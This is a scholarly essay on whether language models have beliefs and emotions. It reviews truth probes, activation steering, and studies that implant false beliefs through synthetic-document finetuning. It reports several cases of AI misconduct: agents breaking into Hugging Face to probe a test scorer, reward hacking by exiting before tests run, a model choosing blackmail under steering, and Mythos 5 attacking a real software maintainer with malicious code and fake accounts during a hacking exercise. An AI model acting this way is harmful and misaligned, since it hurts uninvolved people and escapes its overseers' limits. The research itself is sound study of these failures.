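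Grzankowski and colleagues also suggest that if the two strategies had succeeded completely, we might have had reason to eliminate the everyday concept. That seems too strong. People see faces in clouds, but this is no reason to stop believing in faces. Similarly, proving that chatbots have no beliefs would show that people often misapply the word, but it wouldn't affect whether humans have beliefs.

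### Role play and quasi-beliefs

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we see a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, when a chatbot says "I'd love to help", the desire to help belongs to the character. The system underneath has learned which words are likely to come next, and it lacks the bodily and social life in which human language develops.

Cappelen and Dever reply that role play is a sophisticated mental activity. An actor has to know what the character would say and intend to say it, so the proposal seems to give the model more beliefs and intentions, not fewer. But Shanahan's comparison may not require such knowledge or intention. A film projector shows a character without intending to, and a language model might generate a character's words without planning to pretend.

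Role play doesn't fully explain the Hugging Face case, because the agents really did break in, whereas an actor who plays a burglar doesn't rob anyone. Even if the motives belonged to characters, they helped to explain events outside the story, which is much of what we expect real motives to do.

Mallory proposed, also in 2023, that the users are the ones pretending. Cappelen and Dever think that users' behaviour doesn't fit this. When children use sticks as swords and one breaks, they can decide that the sword has broken or carry on as if it were whole. But if Claude replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain", users can't decide that in the game it has asked about films. Users also don't admit to pretending when asked whether Claude really answered them. If that last point is sound, it also counts against the view that people are pretending when they talk about one another's beliefs.

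The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to postpone the dispute. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition, which is that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretivists say that this is what it means to have a belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief".

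Almost no one needs to object to quasi-beliefs. An eliminativist can accept that people have them, and everyone could agree that a quasi-desire to understand the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face. That makes the word useful to researchers who want to predict what a system will do. But as Chalmers says, it takes little to have quasi-beliefs, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the flat. The word can also mislead a careless reader, who could take "the model has quasi-beliefs" to mean that the model has only an imitation of beliefs, when the sentence leaves open whether it has beliefs.

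Congdon thinks the idea is unhelpful in another way, because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. Congdon would rather say that models "predict" and "steer". Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in places, but thinks they are consistent enough for interpretation to work.

### The case against using the words

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think that mental words encourage people to misunderstand AI systems. People see minds so readily that, in an experiment by Heider and Simmel, they described moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping. Freire and colleagues suggest that fluent language has a similar effect, which they call "linguistic pareidolia" after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT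 sound like someone who means to tell us something. Experts who talk this way can end up assuming the abilities in dispute.

Freire and colleagues also criticise Cappelen and Dever's appeal to conversation. Cappelen and Dever note that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but not with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that a better imitation would also produce a longer-lasting illusion. They are right that the impression alone proves little. But a system that solves new problems does more than give an impression, and calling the result an illusion assumes that no mental states help to explain it.

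They offer "agentic tool" as a safer description of a system that can pursue goals with some independence, though its objectives still come from human design and use. This phrase can also mislead. OpenAI's agents had an assigned objective, to pass the test, but nobody gave them the goal of breaking into Hugging Face. A manager who thought of them as tools might not have expected them to adopt that goal. "They wanted to find out how the scorer worked" is a better warning, as long as nobody concludes that the agents were curious in the way people are.

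The words could also mislead people even if they were true. A hospital could have good reason not to say that its chatbot cares about patients, even if it does on some undemanding account of caring. Freire and colleagues do not say that every such description is mistaken. They want people to describe particular abilities and give evidence for each, which is close to what a dissolver recommends.

### Extending the concept or replacing it

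Cognitive scientists have widened their use of mental words before. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) traces how researchers looked for cognition first in animals such as primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds. This history shows that researchers have not reserved "cognition" for human beings, but it does not show that every extension was justified.

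When people began to say that aeroplanes fly, they extended an old concept. Aeroplanes stay up and travel through the air without flapping their wings, and we can draw most of the same conclusions about them as about a flying bird. The concept of memory changed more when engineers applied the word to computers. Nobody expects a computer's memory to be painful or to fade with age, and we would gain little by asking whether it is memory in the old sense.

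Applying the word "belief" to AI systems could extend the old concept or replace it with a new one. When we learn that a woman believes a bridge is unsafe, we expect her to avoid it, warn her friends, and change her mind if an engineer shows her good evidence. If she tells us it is safe, we conclude that she is lying. If the same conclusions usually hold for an AI system, people who say it believes something are extending the old concept. If only a few hold, they are using the old word for a new concept, and when someone wants to know whether a chatbot lied to her, they will have changed the subject, to borrow Strawson's complaint.

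Some of the proposed terms are new. Chalmers stipulates the meaning of "quasi-belief", and "F-belief" is part of a theory that may or may not describe human belief. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a reply to Cappelen and Dever, agrees with them that traditional theories of language were built around human speakers. If so, a chatbot's failure to fit such a theory may be a reason to revise the theory.

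Researchers disagree about what evidence would show whether belief and desire words apply to AI systems. Cappelen and Dever think we can settle the question without knowing how a model works inside. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching a model's internal features to everyday mental categories is too fragile a method, and that such work should start from behaviour. A functionalist would still want to know what produces the behaviour, because two systems that have behaved alike in every test so far could behave differently in the next.

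Even complete knowledge might not settle whether some AI systems have beliefs. If Brown and Papineau are right that past usage never settled exactly what counts as a belief, we may have to decide whether the word applies to machines. People who talk to chatbots every day could make that decision without noticing.

One test that doesn't depend on such a decision uses role play. An actor playing a man who thinks he can fly doesn't step off the roof, because the part doesn't change the actor's own beliefs. Researchers could give an AI agent a series of roles and check whether any of its behavior, such as where it looks for a file, stays constant across them. If none does, we would have little reason to attribute beliefs to the agent itself rather than to the characters it plays.

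## What researchers find when they look for beliefs and emotions in language models

Researchers use role-play tests to look for beliefs in a system's behavior. They can also look inside a language model, in far more detail than anyone can look inside a brain. They can read every number in the network while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and run the sentence again. Finding nothing that works like a belief would be a reason to say that language models have none. Researchers might instead find one kind of state that works like a belief, or several kinds that deserve separate names.

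### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model represents each word or part of a word, called a token, by a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at each of its layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that predicts something about a sentence from some of these numbers, without receiving the sentence itself. To make a probe for truth, researchers train it on the activations from many sentences that they have labelled true or false.

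Most probes just multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 1 and −1. A sentence with activations (3, 1) would score 2, and one with activations (1, 2) would score −1. The probe turns each score into a probability that the sentence is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

This gives about 0.88 for the first sentence and 0.27 for the second. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true sentences generally lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

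A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it, just as tree rings contain information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. If they add twice the truth direction to (1, 2), they get (3, 0), and the score rises from −1 to 3. If the model now tends to answer that the false sentence is true, the direction probably helps cause its answers.

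### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model is like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and paraphrase. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
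- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as people rely on beliefs, in working out what to write.

An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell was accurate, but their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Other correlates, such as being easy to verify online, are harder to exclude, because researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial sentences and nearly all the true ones are easy to verify.

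A probe can be checked against a program that uses only the wording of the sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. They had trained one probe on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, then tested it on sentences saying that one number is smaller. The wording program got every answer wrong, presumably because putting the larger number first makes the first kind of sentence true and the second kind false. The probe was right 7 per cent of the time in a model with 13 billion weights and 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, in one with 70 billion. But a probe trained on both kinds of sentence was right 97 per cent of the time about translations from Spanish, where the wording program did no better than chance, so that probe had evidently found more than a pattern of words.

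### One truth direction or several

The best direction also depends on the layer and the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for simple statements about cities worked almost perfectly from the fourth layer, but up to the tenth layer it classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers it could handle both. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared much later, and the probes were less reliable when the model had to calculate and keep track of intermediate results. The delay is not surprising, since a person also has to do a sum before judging whether the answer is right.

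Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both general and specialised truth directions exist. They trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes did hardly better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer because a user who claims to be an expert prefers another. A single probe trained on all the types together, including the lies, did well on all of them.

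Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions mathematically and found others that worked for only one type of truth. To test which directions mattered, they steered a smaller model on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The general direction therefore does better on uniformity but worse on use than the specialised ones. The effects are small, though, and a test of factual questions favours directions that specialise in facts.

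Herrmann and Levinstein foresaw something like this. They say that if a model tracks truth in a piecemeal way, it has beliefs in a sense, but no single belief-like representation. A state that tracks truth and guides answers does much of what we expect a belief to do, which counts against saying that the model has no beliefs.

It is still not good evidence for several kinds of belief. A woman may store what she knows about cities and about arithmetic in different parts of her brain, and we would say that she has beliefs about two subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein also admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience, since researchers want to read a model's opinion on questions they cannot answer themselves. To show several kinds of belief, researchers would need to find states that differ in what they do.

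### Giving a model a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied what beliefs do in a model by trying to implant false ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting** puts the claim in the model's instructions.
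- **Mechanistic editing** changes selected weights in order to replace one association with another, such as baking a cake at 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model further on 40,000 computer-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, mixed with ordinary web pages.

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that belief in related tasks as well as repeat it. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted claims in such tasks. They also kept most of the claims when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false, and over four rounds of argument with another model. Prompted models used the claims too, but often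 gave them up when challenged. Mechanistic editing did badly on all of these tests.

Truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they gave similar results for the prompted claims, which the models readily abandoned, so passing this test is not enough for belief. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, identified all but the most plausible falsehoods. But the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of those, so its success does not show that the model disbelieved the implanted claims.

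Results for the false law of gravity were mixed. The model used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may have had two contradictory beliefs, as the man did about Marty and cheesecake, or it may have treated the physics problems as exercises about an imaginary world. Slocum and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Their stricter probe relied partly on features that also respond to hypothetical situations.

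In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document. They then gave it new claims and counted a success only if it acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

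Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When the original model processed a false claim, the method yielded words like "false" and "wrong". Such words hardly appeared for the trained model, which suggests that it did not internally represent the claim as false. But the trained model stopped asserting its claims more easily under pressure than models trained on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, much like Chalmers's "quasi-belief".

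An implanted belief can pass the behavioural tests and still lack an effect we would expect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to do this often begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as attempting blackmail. This doesn't happen if their instructions during training describe the hacking as acceptable, so a model that already believed it was acceptable might be protected too.

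The model defended reward hacking when questioned, and applied the idea in related tasks. Yet once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had not read the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the model's statements about hacking but left in place an older association between hacking and bad conduct.

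The man on the glass floor is in a similar position, but we don't usually conclude from his fear that he only shallowly believes the floor is safe. The model may likewise have had one kind of state that it expressed and reasoned with, and another that affected how it learned. But Jose and Stastny also suspect that the documents strengthened the old association. If so, we may learn more from the result about a badly chosen set of documents than about kinds of belief.

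### Changing one belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that nobody could add or remove a single belief in a network like theirs. The new experiments partly support this. Mechanistic editing, the closest method to replacing one stored item, often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others. Training on synthetic documents works better, but it isn't restricted to the weights that store a particular fact.

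It also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. Someone who learns that cakes bake at a higher temperature should revise her opinions about ovens, but she has no reason to change her mind about which rivers exist.

Still, the training makes a fairly specific difference to what a model does. Researchers can compare a model that has the belief with one that lacks it and trace the effects on recipes and budgets, much as geneticists trace the effects of a gene. Egan's defence of scattered beliefs needed this sort of evidence. But the evidence answers only part of the 1990 argument, because Inspector Clouseau holds both beliefs and the question is which one he reasoned from. To test this, researchers could implant two claims that each support the same conclusion, then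 steer against one while the model reasons. If the conclusion disappeared on some occasions but not others, that would be some reason to think the model had been relying on that belief only when the conclusion disappeared.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have used similar methods to study emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the stories. After some further cleaning, this gave them a direction for each emotion.

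The researchers then checked that activity along the emotion directions depended on more than particular words. In one test, they gave the model messages that differed only in how much Tylenol the user had taken for back pain, and the activity changed with the dose.

The directions also affected what Claude chose. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities, then rated each activity by how often Claude chose it, using the kind of rating given to chess players. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Claude could blackmail someone at a simulated company. It did so 22 per cent of the time without steering, 72 per cent of the time when the researchers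 steered it towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and never when they steered it the opposite way.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say they do not imply that Claude feels anything. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. The researchers found no lasting activity that amounted to an emotional state of Claude's own, although the model can keep track of such a state by looking back at earlier text.

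*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model can therefore represent fear without being afraid itself. Researchers would have evidence of the model's own emotion if they found a state that tracked what had happened to the model and that the model's knowledge of human emotions could not fully explain. The steering results don't provide this evidence. If we could make a novelist think constantly about desperation, her characters would probably behave worse even if she were not desperate herself.

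These states are least like affect programs, the fast, bodily kind among Griffiths's three kinds of emotion. Claude has no racing heart, and it reacts to the Tylenol message only after working out what the dose means. The states are more like guilt and other higher cognitive emotions in that respect. But guilt about a friend's birthday differs from them because it concerns one's own conduct and can last for days.

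Claude's apparent emotions seem closest to socially sustained pretences. Like a man who goes on a rampage after losing his job, Claude may be following a social pattern, though it learned the pattern from human writing about desperate people. The comparison is loose because the man really has lost his job.

The study could not have tested Griffiths's division. The researchers used the same procedure to find the directions for fear and guilt, and they say it would also work for concepts such as hunger. A model could represent the concepts of fear and guilt in the same way even if the emotions themselves depend on different mechanisms in people.

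### When a model's answers and actions disagree

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The target was a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It meanwhile referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

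In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

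After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

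This looks like what Stich had in mind when he suggested that what people say and what they do might have separate sources. It is better evidence than the insomnia experiment, because the researchers could give the same model the same summary many times and found the mismatch in several models. It gives us some reason to ask separately what a model will say and what it will act on. But at least four explanations of the mismatch don't require the model to have two kinds of belief.

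Perhaps the model did not think about the harm until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A person who knows that the shops close early on Sundays can similarly fail to think of it and set out for them at six.

The model's belief may also have changed while it worked. Mythos 5 often concluded for poor reasons that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the aim of finishing the task biases what the model concludes. If so, the model's actions fitted what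 it believed at the time, and it believed something else when questioned.

The model may instead have believed throughout that the attack was harmful but cared more about finishing, as people often do. In a further set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and when it held back, the reasons in its chain of thought were mainly practical obstacles. The instruction not to attack prevented most attacks, so what the model read could still affect what it did. But an instruction can change a model's aims without changing what it believes about the maintainer.

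Finally, the replays were simulated, so a model that noticed this could attack without expecting to hurt anyone and still answer the question as if the situation were real. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison for this reason. They think the problem had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5.

They also suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. This could explain how the mismatch arose, but it is compatible with there being either one kind of belief or two.

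Järviniemi and colleagues relied on what the models wrote. Activations might help to separate these explanations, though the failures on sycophantic lies suggest that a probe would need training on similar cases to work in this setting. If a working probe showed that the model represented the maintainer as real while writing the malicious code, the model probably cared more about finishing. If the model represented him as simulated, it had changed its mind or had noticed the simulation. If it represented him as neither, it probably hadn't considered the question. The case for two kinds of belief would be strong if the model regularly had one representation that guided its answers and a conflicting one that guided its actions, and if steering either one didn't change the other's effects.
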